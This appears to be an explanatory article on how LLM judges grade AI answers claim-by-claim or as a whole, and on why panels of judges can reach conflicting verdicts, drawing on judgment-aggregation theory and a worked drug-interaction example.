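# Premise-wise and holistic grading of AI outputs, and why their verdicts conflict

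## What do premise-wise and holistic graders do?

To grade an AI system's answer, a premise-wise grader judges each claim, reasoning step or criterion separately and combines the verdicts by a fixed rule. A holistic grader looks at the whole answer and gives one overall verdict. Schoolteachers use both methods when some add up points from a mark scheme and others read an essay to the end and give it a grade. The two methods can reach conflicting verdicts on the same answer. Judgment aggregation, a theory that grew out of split verdicts in courts, partly explains why.

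The grader is often an LLM judge, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) instructed to grade another model's output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common arrangements. The judge can score a single answer, for instance from 1 to 10, compare two answers and pick the better one, or rate an answer against a reference answer that it receives along with the question.

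People use LLM judges mainly because human graders cost too much. For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about four dollars to check each machine-written biography for errors. At that rate, human checks of the 6,500 biographies that the team later graded automatically would have cost $26,000. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found that under 1% of conference papers on text generation used LLM judges before 2023. In 2025, 46% used LLM judges and 43% used human graders. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the LLM judge's verdicts with human ones.

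Developers use these grades to compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, gives scores for answers about health. In training, developers can turn the grade into a reward, a number that the model is trained to increase. They also use judges to check outputs before they take effect. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model judges certain commands before they run and blocks those it rates unsafe.

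### A running example

Suppose a chatbot recommends a medicine to a patient who already takes another drug. Let R stand for "the answer is safe to follow", P for "the dose is right" and Q for "the medicine does not clash with the patient's other drug". Then R holds if and only if P and Q both hold. A statement of this kind is a connection rule. Everyone accepts it in advance, and anyone who has judged the premises P and Q can use it to derive the conclusion R. Real prescribing involves more conditions, such as allergies and kidney disease, but two are enough to produce the conflict between premise-wise and holistic verdicts.

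A premise-wise grader decides P and Q and derives R from them, while a holistic grader decides R directly. Graders who never made a mistake would always agree, whichever method they used, because the rule allows only one correct verdict.

### From an answer to a score

In this example, the medicine is ibuprofen and the other drug is warfarin, a blood thinner. Taking them together raises the risk of bleeding. The chatbot answers, "Ibuprofen is a painkiller that you can buy without a prescription. Adults can take 400 milligrams up to three times a day, and it does not interact with your other medicine." A premise-wise pipeline scores this answer in four steps. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, call the approach the "dominant framework" for checking long answers.

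A premise-wise grader first uses a language model to split the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The two sentences of the ibuprofen answer contain four claims, which are that ibuprofen is a painkiller, that it needs no prescription, that the dose is a certain amount, and that there is no interaction. Sentences are too coarse a unit to grade. Min and colleagues found that sentences in biographies ChatGPT wrote in 2023 held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

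Systems differ widely in how finely they split text into claims. On the same test sets, Magomere and colleagues counted an average of 22.9 claims from FActScore's splitting method, 8.1 from their own and 1.7 from a third. A splitting model may also correct a claim while copying it, which hides an error that the checker should catch. The extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore includes an instruction to copy every claim exactly, however implausible or contradictory it looks.

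Next, each claim has to make sense alone. A checker who sees only "it does not interact with your other medicine" can't tell which medicines are meant, so the pipeline rewrites it as "ibuprofen does not interact with warfarin". *WildClaims* (2025) gives the example "It was released in 2010", where "it" is the first iPad. Researchers call this rewriting decontextualization, and some test for it. In *TriQua* (2026), an LLM judge first reads only the claim and looks for words that refer to something outside it. The claim fails if the original text explains those words, because the splitter should have included the explanation, but passes if the original is just as vague.

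In the third step, the pipeline looks for evidence in a source such as Wikipedia or the web, and a verifier model labels the claim "supported" or "not supported". SAFE, one of several later checkers that *ElementCheck* (2026) summarizes, runs web searches for every claim. This gets more expensive as the number of claims grows, so *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims so that they can share evidence.

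Last comes aggregation, the rule that turns many verdicts into one. FActScore, the 2023 method from which much of this work descends, takes a plain average:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $A_y$ is the list of its atomic claims and $C$ is the chosen source. The bracket is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise, so $f(y)$ is the share of claims that the source supports. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the questions it answered. Min and colleagues wanted a measure that could distinguish bad answers from worse ones. In their example, one biography scores 66.7% and another 10%, but a rule that required support for every claim would give both zero.

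They acknowledged two assumptions. The score gives every claim equal weight, and it measures precision (how much of what the answer asserts has support) but not recall (how much of what it should have covered is there). Both assumptions matter for the ibuprofen answer, which scores 75% because three of its four claims are true, even though the false one could put the patient in hospital.

Other rules are stricter. Magomere and colleagues use conjunctive aggregation, which counts a sentence as supported only if every claim in it is supported. The ibuprofen answer fails under that rule.

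The choice of rule can change a reader's impression of the same verdicts. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives two error rates for each model. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of answers contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the two figures were nearly equal, at 4.5% and 4.8%. An o3 answer had 7.7 correct claims on average, which implies roughly one incorrect claim per answer, so many of those errors must have been minor or concentrated in the same answers. The 22.0% figure describes whole answers, but it is still premise-wise because it comes from applying a rule to verdicts on claims.

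### Rubrics and the weighted sum

FActScore splits an answer into claims, whereas a rubric splits the standard for a good answer into a list of criteria, often weighted. A rubric can therefore require something that the answer never mentions, while a list of claims can contain only what the answer asserts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which rate several qualities on a scale, from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

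With yes-or-no criteria the usual score is a weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. A language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of their questions and labelled every criterion. The researchers then gave 1.0 to "Essential" criteria, 0.7 to "Important" ones and 0.3 to "Optional" ones. A fourth label, "Pitfall", carried 0.9 and marked mistakes that the answer should avoid.

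A rubric for the patient's question might have four criteria. The answer should give the right dose (1.0), take account of the warfarin (1.0), say when to see a doctor (0.7) and use plain language (0.3). The weights add up to 3.0. An answer that does everything except take account of the warfarin scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 3.0 = 0.67. A terse, clumsy answer that only gets the dose right and deals with the warfarin also scores (1.0 + 1.0) / 3.0 = 0.67. The first answer is dangerous and the second is safe, but any pass mark will pass both or fail both. In general, additive aggregation lets success on one part make up for failure on another, whereas the connection rule "R if and only if P and Q" requires both P and Q.

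In the strictest form of rubric grading, the judge grades one criterion at a time. The judge in *Rubricon* (2026) receives a response and a single criterion, then outputs 0 or 1. It grades each criterion three times because its verdicts vary from run to run.

### Three practices called "holistic"

Researchers use the word "holistic" for at least three different things, so two papers can seem to disagree when they differ only in terminology.

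In the simplest case, the judge gets no rubric. It reads the question and the answer and gives an overall verdict, such as a score from 1 to 10 or a preference between two answers. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) lists well-known benchmarks that work this way, including MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto. For the patient's question, the judge would only have to say whether the answer is safe to follow.

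Some judges read a rubric and still return a single score. WildBench, another benchmark on that list, gives the judge a checklist for each task as guidance and collects one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this "implicit aggregation". The judge weighs the criteria itself, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, uses a version with three possible verdicts (supported, partially supported, unsupported). The judge gets a rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and is told not to break the answer into claims. In the medicine example, the judge would bear P and Q in mind and then rule on R. The same judge can work with or without a rubric. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) has a prompt of each kind for scoring single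 answers.

"Holistic" can also describe a practice that returns no overall verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, describe "whole-rubric (holistic) judgments", in which the judge reads every criterion at once but gives a separate verdict on each. Malaquias Junior and colleagues call the same practice "rubric scoring" and contrast it with holistic scoring. It is a hybrid, because the judge gives verdicts on parts and a formula combines them, as in premise-wise grading, but the judge sees all the criteria while deciding each one. In the example, the judge would decide P and Q together, and the rule would determine R.

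The hybrid is popular because the judge processes a long conversation once instead of a dozen times, which saves money. But it may produce a halo effect, known from research on human raters, in which a good or bad impression of one quality affects the rating of another. A judge that has just rated the chatbot's dosing as careful may grade its handling of warfarin more leniently. Rao and Callison-Burch cite this risk as their reason for making one-criterion-at-a-time grading the main method in their tests.

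### Why both methods have users

Premise-wise grading lets anyone who doubts a grade find the line about warfarin, see the verdict beside it and dispute that verdict alone. *Autorubric* (2026) argues that it also helps developers, who can see which criteria a system fails and work on those, whereas they can't tell from a single low score where to start. Holistic grading takes in things that no single claim contains. An answer may put its warning about bleeding after the instructions for taking the tablets, spend five paragraphs on the dose and half a line on the danger, or leave out the other drug. Zhang attributes the trouble with omissions to which answer is split. Candidate-side decomposition splits the answer under test, which produces no list of what is missing, so a judge can approve every claim in an incomplete answer. Reference-side decomposition splits the model answer instead and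 checks whether each piece appears in the answer under test. In Zhang's experiments, which design labels answers more accurately depends on what the label measures.

Both methods are in use. Most research on LLM judges has dealt with single scores and pairwise preferences, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), but prominent benchmarks for instruction-following, research replication and medical chat have recently adopted yes-or-no criteria. These criteria are also used to grade AI agents, whose long records of actions are harder to judge. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how reliably a judge can check one criterion against such output.

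Companies publish several kinds of grade together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) includes rubric scores for health answers, the share of claims with a factual error, and the share of answers with at least one such error. Gunjal and colleagues trained models both on the weighted sum and on a single score the judge gave after reading the same kind of rubric. The single score did better overall, but the weighted sum was easier to interpret, and they left the choice to practitioners.

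## How can a panel accept every premise and still reject the conclusion?

A developer who doesn't trust one LLM judge can use three and let them vote, but then has to decide what they vote on. Under the premise-based procedure, the panel votes on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each judge reaches a conclusion alone and the panel votes only on those conclusions. Courts with several judges have the same choice, and in some cases the choice determines who wins.

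### Three judges and a contract

Kornhauser and Sager (2004) illustrate this in *The Many as One* with an example they had made famous among legal scholars a decade earlier. A plaintiff sues for breach of contract before three judges. The defendant is liable if and only if the parties had a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges see the case as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
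|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the court votes on each issue separately, it finds by two to one that the contract was valid and by two to one that the defendant broke it, so the defendant is liable. If the court votes on the case as a whole, the defendant wins by two to one, even though no judge has changed their mind or made a logical error.

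Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox. In most cases, they wrote, the court reaches the same result whether it votes on the case as a whole or on each issue. When the results differ, the court has a hard choice, because voting on the case respects the judges' final views, while voting on the issues gives the court a rationale (Mongin, *Judgment Aggregation*, 2018). The mathematician Poisson and, in 1921, Vacca described similar paradoxes before lawyers did, as Liu and Xia mention in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021).

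### The same votes from three LLM judges

Three LLM judges now grade the chatbot's advice to take ibuprofen with warfarin. As before, R ("the answer is safe to follow") holds if and only if P ("the dose is right") and Q ("the drugs don't clash") both hold. Judge A accepts both P and Q. Judge B accepts P but rejects Q because of the bleeding risk. Judge C misses the bleeding risk and accepts Q, but wrongly rejects P, judging the dose too high.

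| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority row breaks the connection rule even though each judge's row obeys it, because different pairs of judges form the majorities for P and Q. A and B accept P, and A and C accept Q. Only A accepts both, so only A accepts R. Here the vote on R happens to protect the patient, although C votes against the answer for a bad reason. This example doesn't show which procedure is right more often.

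Research teams already use both kinds of vote. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three LLM judges from different companies vote on one assertion at a time. In *SLMJury* (2026), three small language models each rule on a whole solution, and a label with two votes wins. If a panel takes only one kind of vote, the conflict stays hidden, even when its members' opinions have the pattern in the table. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) gives this as one reason the paradox may seem rarer than it is.

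### From two methods to one contradiction

Pettit (2001) argued in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the problem is not specific to courts. He imagined employee-owners deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to give up the rise if and only if the danger is serious and the protection would work. If their opinions split as the judges' did, a majority accepts each premise, but a majority also votes to keep the pay rise.

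Pettit called this a "discursive" problem because it can arise in any group that bases joint judgments on reasons. He preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group merely faces a choice between two options that each have a drawback. Voting on the conclusion may produce a decision that clashes with premises the group accepts, while voting on the premises may produce a decision that most members reject.

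The same thing happens when the connection rule contains "or" instead of "and". Suppose a filter should block an answer if and only if the answer reveals private data or gives dangerous instructions. One judge finds private data, another finds dangerous instructions, and the third finds neither. Two of the three want to block the answer, but neither ground has a majority.

Pettit's version also changed what needs explaining. Kornhauser and Sager had described two methods that give different results. In the discursive dilemma, Mongin points out, the emphasis moves to the whole set of propositions that the group accepts by majority vote:

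$$\{P,\; Q,\; R \leftrightarrow (P \wedge Q),\; \neg R\}$$

The group accepts that the dose is right, that the drugs don't clash, that the answer is safe if and only if both hold, and that the answer is not safe. These four statements can't all be true. Nothing in the set marks which statements were premises, so a theory about such sets can cover any collection of connected propositions. Dietrich and Mongin (2010) concede in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* that a lawyer might object to this, since the original paradox was a conflict between two methods of deciding a case.

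A group that treats all the propositions alike can also keep its verdict on the conclusion and revise a premise. If two of three judges insist that the medical advice is unsafe, the panel might infer that it was wrong about the dose or the interaction and recheck both.

### The impossibility theorems

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no aggregation rule in a broad class, which includes majority voting, can avoid the contradiction. These rules take every member's verdicts on a set of propositions and return verdicts for the group. The group's verdicts should be complete (for each proposition, the group accepts it or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted).

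The rule for combining members' judgments is subject to three conditions. Universal domain requires it to work for every combination of opinions that rational members could hold. Anonymity requires it to ignore who holds which opinion. Systematicity requires it to give the same verdict on any two propositions with the same backers. A theorem shows that no rule can meet all three conditions and always return complete, consistent and deductively closed verdicts.

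The example of the three LLM judges shows why. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two (B and C) accept "P and Q are not both true". Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of judges who accept a proposition can matter, so the panel must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q are both true", which implies P, a proposition it did not accept. The same argument works for any larger odd number of judges. For an even number, List and Pettit construct a case in which equally many judges accept "P and Q" and its negation, so the panel must accept both or neither.

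Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, as List and Pettit acknowledged. A hospital might reasonably demand more votes for "the drugs don't clash" than for "the answer uses plain language". Later theorists therefore replaced it with a weaker condition, and the result that Mongin calls the canonical theorem uses four:

- Independence means that the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that same proposition. Different propositions may have different thresholds.
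- Unanimity preservation means that if every member accepts a proposition, so does the group.
- Monotonicity means that extra support for a proposition never turns the group against it.
- Non-dictatorship means that there is no member whose opinions the group adopts every time, whatever the others think.

Whether a rule can satisfy all four conditions depends on how closely the propositions are logically connected. The agenda is the list of propositions under judgment, with their negations. One proposition conditionally entails another if, together with extra assumptions, it implies the other. These assumptions must be compatible with the first proposition and, separately, with the negation of the second. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other.

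The medicine agenda is path-connected when the connection rule is among the propositions judged. A chain of implications then leads from P to its negation in three steps. Each step uses the connection rule, and the other assumptions may change from step to step. First, P implies that Q is false, assuming the answer is not safe. Second, if Q is false, the answer is not safe. Third, if the answer is not safe, then P is false, assuming Q is true.

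For path-connected agendas, no rule that always gives complete and consistent verdicts satisfies all four conditions, even on a panel of two. Mongin credits this version to Nehring and Puppe, who also showed that every agenda that isn't path-connected allows at least one such rule to satisfy all four. Majority voting with an odd number of panelists meets the four conditions, so on a path-connected agenda it must sometimes produce a contradiction, as it did in the contract case. Dokow and Holzman later showed that the theorem holds without monotonicity if the agenda also has a minimal contradictory set that becomes consistent when two of its propositions are negated. The medicine agenda has such a set. In the set displayed above, for example, changing P and Q to "not P" and "not Q" removes the contradiction.

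### Does voting on premises escape?

The premise-based procedure drops independence for the conclusion, because the panel ignores its members' direct votes on it. Dietrich and Mongin studied rules that satisfy independence only on the premises, and added the modest requirement that the group never overrule a unanimous vote on a premise or a conclusion. They proved that these conditions together lead back to dictatorship over the premises if the premises have enough logical connections, including connections that run through the conclusion.

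The severity of this problem depends on whether the judges vote on the connection rule. If they do, and it counts as a premise, the medicine agenda meets Dietrich and Mongin's conditions, and the only voting rule left is dictatorship by one judge. If everyone takes the connection rule for granted and votes only on P and Q, majority voting works, because it can't overturn a unanimous rejection of R. A judge who rejects R accepts at most one of the two premises, so when every judge rejects R, there are too few acceptances for both premises to win a majority.

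A third premise removes that protection. Suppose the answer is safe only if the patient also has no allergy to the medicine, and each judge rejects a different premise.

| | Dose right? | No clash? | No allergy? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three judges think the answer is unsafe, but a premise-based panel declares it safe. List and Pettit describe the same pattern among the employees, who also consider whether they can bear the loss of pay. In a variant of their theorem, Dietrich and Mongin show that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When three premises together contradict the denial of the conclusion, dictatorship is the only rule that gives complete and consistent verdicts, preserves unanimity, never penalizes extra support, and treats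 every premise and every denial of a premise by the same standard. A rubric that requires an answer to pass three criteria meets this condition on the premises.

### What each way out gives up

A panel can still avoid contradictions if it gives up one of the conditions, and List and Pettit classify the options by which condition each gives up. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because votes on the conclusion no longer count. It also requires the panel to agree on which propositions are the premises. That is easy with a published rubric, but harder when one judge infers from the dose that the advice is dangerous and another is already sure it is dangerous and then looks for a reason. The conclusion-based procedure leaves the group without a verdict on the premises, so a developer learns that the answer failed but not what the panel thinks is wrong with it.

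Another route is to relax universal domain and hope that opinions never split in the troublesome way. List found a pattern that guarantees this for an odd number of members. If the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, majority voting reproduces the opinions of the person in the middle. LLM judges who differ only in strictness would line up like this, because a lenient judge would accept everything that a stricter one accepts. Judges A, B and C can't line up this way, because only A accepts R, which puts A at one end, while the votes on P and Q put A between B and C. So a panel can handle differences in strictness better than differences in which faults its members notice.

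Giving up anonymity means giving one judge special authority. A developer could let the strongest model decide every case, or only the cases where the panel's verdicts contradict each other. The other judges then have little or no influence on the cases where they disagree.

A group can also give up completeness by requiring a larger majority and leaving some questions open. List showed that with *k* propositions to vote on, a threshold of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* prevents contradictions. Fewer than one member in *k* rejects each accepted proposition, so all the dissenters together make up less than the whole group, and at least one consistent member accepts everything the group accepts. For P, Q and R the threshold is more than two-thirds, which on a panel of three means unanimity. For nine criteria and an overall verdict it is more than 90%. List and Pettit warn that a group that needs that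 much agreement to act would often be unable to do anything.

If the connection rule is fixed in advance, the panel can also use a veto rule, accepting each of P, Q and R only if every judge accepts it and otherwise rejecting it. The panel's verdicts are then always complete and consistent, because all the judges accept R exactly when all of them accept both P and Q. The veto rule satisfies all four conditions of the canonical theorem, which is possible because the agenda without the connection rule is not path-connected. However, a single judge can make the panel reject any answer. In the example, the panel would reject the advice both for the bleeding risk that B noticed and for the dose, even though the dose was correct.

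Researchers in computer science have developed rules that abandon independence altogether. These rules select the consistent set of verdicts closest to the members' sets taken as wholes. If each changed verdict counts as one step, the result for judges A, B and C is a three-way tie. Each judge's own set is four steps in total from the three judges' sets, and rejecting everything is five.

In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) proposed that judges choose their voting method by a "metavote". The court would first discuss whether the outcome or the reasons matter more in the case, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are, and then vote on the method. A company that runs a grading panel could settle the same questions when it designs the panel.

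### How often do the votes split this way?

For two premises, List gives an exact condition. Let $n$ be the number of judges, $n_{PQ}$ the number who accept both premises, $n_{P}$ the number who accept only P and $n_{Q}$ the number who accept only Q. The panel accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion if and only if

$$n_{PQ}+n_{P}>\tfrac{n}{2}, \qquad n_{PQ}+n_{Q}>\tfrac{n}{2}, \qquad n_{PQ}<\tfrac{n}{2}$$

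A three-judge panel accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion only when one judge accepts both premises, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. If the judges form their opinions independently and with the same probabilities, the chance of this split is six times the product of the probabilities of those three opinions, because there are six ways to assign the opinions to the judges. When all four possible opinions are equally likely, the chance is 6 × 0.25³, or 9.4%. The maximum is 22.2%, when each of the three opinions has a probability of one-third.

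List calculated the chances for eight sets of probabilities, four of which are below. The column headings give the percentage chances that a judge accepts both premises, only P, only Q, and neither.

| Judges | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 49 / 20 / 20 / 11 | 51 / 20 / 20 / 9 | 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% | 21.6% |
| 11 | 21.6% | 35.7% | 34.3% | 61.9% |
| 31 | 24.9% | 51.8% | 44.2% | 91.0% |
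| 101 | 25.0% | 58.0% | 42.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,001 | 25.0% | 73.7% | 26.3% | about 100% |

When all opinions are equally likely, the chance that a panel accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion approaches 25% as the panel grows. A large panel is as likely as not to accept each premise, so it accepts both a quarter of the time, and it almost never accepts the conclusion, because only about a quarter of its members do. With other probabilities, the chance of this conflict approaches either 0% or 100%. In the two middle columns, 49% and 51% of judges accept both premises. The chance of conflict is almost the same in both columns for panels of three, but as the panel grows, it rises towards 100% in the 49% column, because most judges reject the conclusion, and falls towards zero in the 51% column, because most accept it.

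A panel can accept every premise and still reject the conclusion even when its judges are usually right about each premise. Suppose both premises are true and each judge is right about each one 60% of the time, independently. A majority of a large panel will then accept each premise, but only 36% of the judges will accept both, so a majority will reject the conclusion. For this conflict to disappear as the panel grows, judges need to be right about each premise more than 70.7% of the time (the square root of one-half). With *k* true premises, the threshold is the *k*th root of one-half, which is 93.3% for ten premises and 96.6% for twenty.

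Liu and Xia extended these results to any number of premises, any logical connection and any voting threshold. Their model allows the members' underlying leanings to correlate in any way, as long as the random noise in their votes is independent. In each of the worst and best cases for a given range of leanings, the chance of a paradox is zero, shrinks exponentially as the group grows, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or doesn't shrink. They also noted that data on real cases is scarce because courts and similar bodies decide rarely and often in private.

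List offers one piece of anecdotal evidence, from a 1990 referendum in California. Voters passed two of three related environmental propositions and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of sampled voters had chosen that combination. If another decision had depended on the combination, few voters would have supported both the decision and the grounds for it.

### What carries over to AI graders

The theory explains a conflict only if there are several judges. A single judge who decides P and Q and follows the connection rule has also decided R, so the two methods give the same verdict. If one LLM judge's premise-wise grade contradicts its own holistic grade, that judge has been inconsistent or has applied another standard.

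The conflict also requires a strict connection rule, which FActScore doesn't use because it reports the share of supported claims. If each judge's score is an average over claims and the panel's score is an average over judges, the order of averaging makes no difference. Judges A, B and C would give the ibuprofen answer average scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 across P and Q, for a panel score of 0.67. Averaging the votes on each claim first also gives 0.67.

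Scores can still diverge when a panel uses medians or majorities. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultation, scores models by the share of items that each judge marks as satisfied and takes the median of three judges' scores, so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't move the result much. For A, B and C, the median is 0.5. A majority vote on each item gives 1, because both items pass. These scores don't contradict each other as "safe" and "not safe" do, and List and Pettit explicitly confined their theorem to yes-or-no judgments. But a pass mark of 0.8 turns the scores back into verdicts, and the answer then fails by the median and passes by the item-by-item vote.

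The dilemma matters little when grades are matters of taste. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Two think food quality should decide, and two think the ribs are better, but two want to go to the bistro, one of them because it is nearby. They argue that it would be bizarre to send the group to the rib restaurant because majorities agreed on the reasons for going there. People who say which of two chatbot replies they like better are in the same position as the friends. The conflict does matter when judges rule on whether a dose is safe, because their answer has to meet a standard outside themselves.

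List's percentages also assume that judges err independently, which LLM judges do not. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and the panel did at most slightly better than its best member. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, the median of three LLM judges was less accurate on every set of graded work than the best judge they compared it with. On 83 items that another automated judge, Jev, had confidently got wrong, the median gave the same wrong answer every time. Judges who overlook the same faults cast the same votes, so shared errors should make these splits rarer than List's table predicts without making the panel's verdicts more reliable.

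By contrast, a longer rubric can make it more likely that a panel passes an answer on every criterion but rejects it overall. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, which used three judges, the pair that agreed most still disagreed on 11.1% of verdicts. Each split vote counts as a disagreement for two of the three pairs, so at least about one vote in six was split. Suppose an answer must meet every criterion and a panel of three passes it on all of them, but each criterion has a one-in-ten chance of passing by only two to one. If the splits are independent and each judge is equally likely to be the dissenter, at least two judges will have rejected the answer overall in 0.7% of cases with two criteria, 19% with ten and 49% with twenty. If the same judge casts every dissenting vote, the other two always accept the answer, so the panel never rejects it.

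No published study appears to count how often a panel of LLM judges accepts every premise and rejects the conclusion. Rao and Callison-Burch come closest. They ran judges on one criterion at a time and on whole rubrics, and also tested a three-judge median, but in both kinds of run the judges graded criteria rather than the answer as a whole. To count the conflicts, researchers would have to fix a connection rule in advance and ask every judge for a verdict on each premise and a separate one on the whole answer.

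## Which panel procedure reaches the right verdict more often?

When a panel accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures give opposite verdicts, so one of them is wrong. The impossibility theorems don't show which one, because they concern only whether judgments are consistent. To compare the procedures for accuracy, theorists had to assume that each premise is in fact true or false and that each judge has some chance of getting it right.

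### The jury theorem

The assumption goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published a theorem about majority votes in 1785. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, state it for an odd number *n* of voters, at least three, who judge one proposition. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which lies between one-half and 1, and one voter's mistakes don't make another's more or less likely. The majority is then right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The exact chance is

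$$M = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which adds up the probabilities that exactly *k* voters are right, for every *k* large enough to be a majority. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

Bovens and Rabinowicz studied conclusions that depend on two premises. In their example, a university department votes on whether a colleague deserves tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. They assume that each voter judges both premises equally well and recognizes a false premise as reliably as a true one. They also assume that a voter who is wrong about the teaching is no more likely to be wrong about the research. List's model is nearly the same, but it allows voters to be better at judging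 one premise than the other.

### Three judges, worked through

Suppose three LLM judges grade the chatbot's medical advice, and each is right about each premise with probability 0.7. As before, the answer is safe to follow (R) if and only if the dose is right (P) and the drugs don't clash (Q).

When an answer is safe, the premise-based panel passes it if a majority accepts P and a majority accepts Q, which happens with probability 0.784 × 0.784 = 0.615. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a judge accepts R only after accepting both premises, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. At least two judges must accept R, so the panel passes the answer with probability 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 = 0.485. This is slightly worse than a single judge, because majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time.

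Now suppose the dose is right but the drugs clash. The premise-based panel goes wrong only if it accepts both premises, with probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169, so it is right 83.1% of the time. A single judge wrongly accepts R with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. At least two judges do so with probability 0.21³ + 3 × 0.21² × 0.79 = 0.114, so the conclusion-based panel is right 88.6% of the time. The figures are the same if the dose is wrong but the drugs don't clash.

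If both premises are false, the premise-based panel errs with probability 0.216² = 0.047. A single judge accepts R only by getting both premises wrong, which has probability 0.09. A majority vote on R errs only if at least two judges do this, which has probability 0.023.

| Premises actually true | Correct verdict | Premise-based panel right | Conclusion-based panel right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Safe | 61.5% | 48.5% |
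| Exactly one | Unsafe | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither | Unsafe | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Average over the four equally likely cases | | 80.7% | 80.9% |

The average counts the middle row twice, since either premise can be the true one. The two panels are almost tied on this average, but they make different mistakes. Out of 1,000 answers, 250 are safe and 750 are unsafe. The premise-based panel rejects 96 of the safe answers and accepts 96 of the unsafe ones. The conclusion-based panel rejects 129 safe answers and accepts 63 unsafe ones. A company whose chatbot advises patients on warfarin would probably tolerate more false rejections to get fewer false acceptances. A company that grades recipe suggestions might prefer the premise-based panel because it rejects fewer safe answers.

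Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this choice, because a panel that rejected every answer without reading it would still be right 75% of the time here.

The comparison also depends on what share of the answers are good. If each premise is true 90% of the time, the same formulas give the premise-based panel a 65.7% chance of reaching the right verdict and the conclusion-based panel a 56.2% chance. If each premise is true only 30% of the time, the chances are 87.1% and 89.5%. Bovens and Rabinowicz found the premise-based procedure more accurate over most of the range they examined. The conclusion-based procedure tends to do better when the panel is small, its members are not very competent, and few answers meet the standard.

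Whatever these numbers are, a premise-based panel accepts every answer that a conclusion-based panel with the same opinions accepts, and sometimes others. If a majority accepts R, its members also accept P and Q, so both premises pass. *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* (Miyashita, 2021) proves this for any number of premises joined by "and", and for any voting threshold as long as extra support never counts against a proposition. With "or", the order reverses. A filter that blocks answers containing private data or dangerous instructions will block more of them if its judges vote on the conclusion. In both examples, voting on the conclusion lets fewer answers through to the user.

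### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

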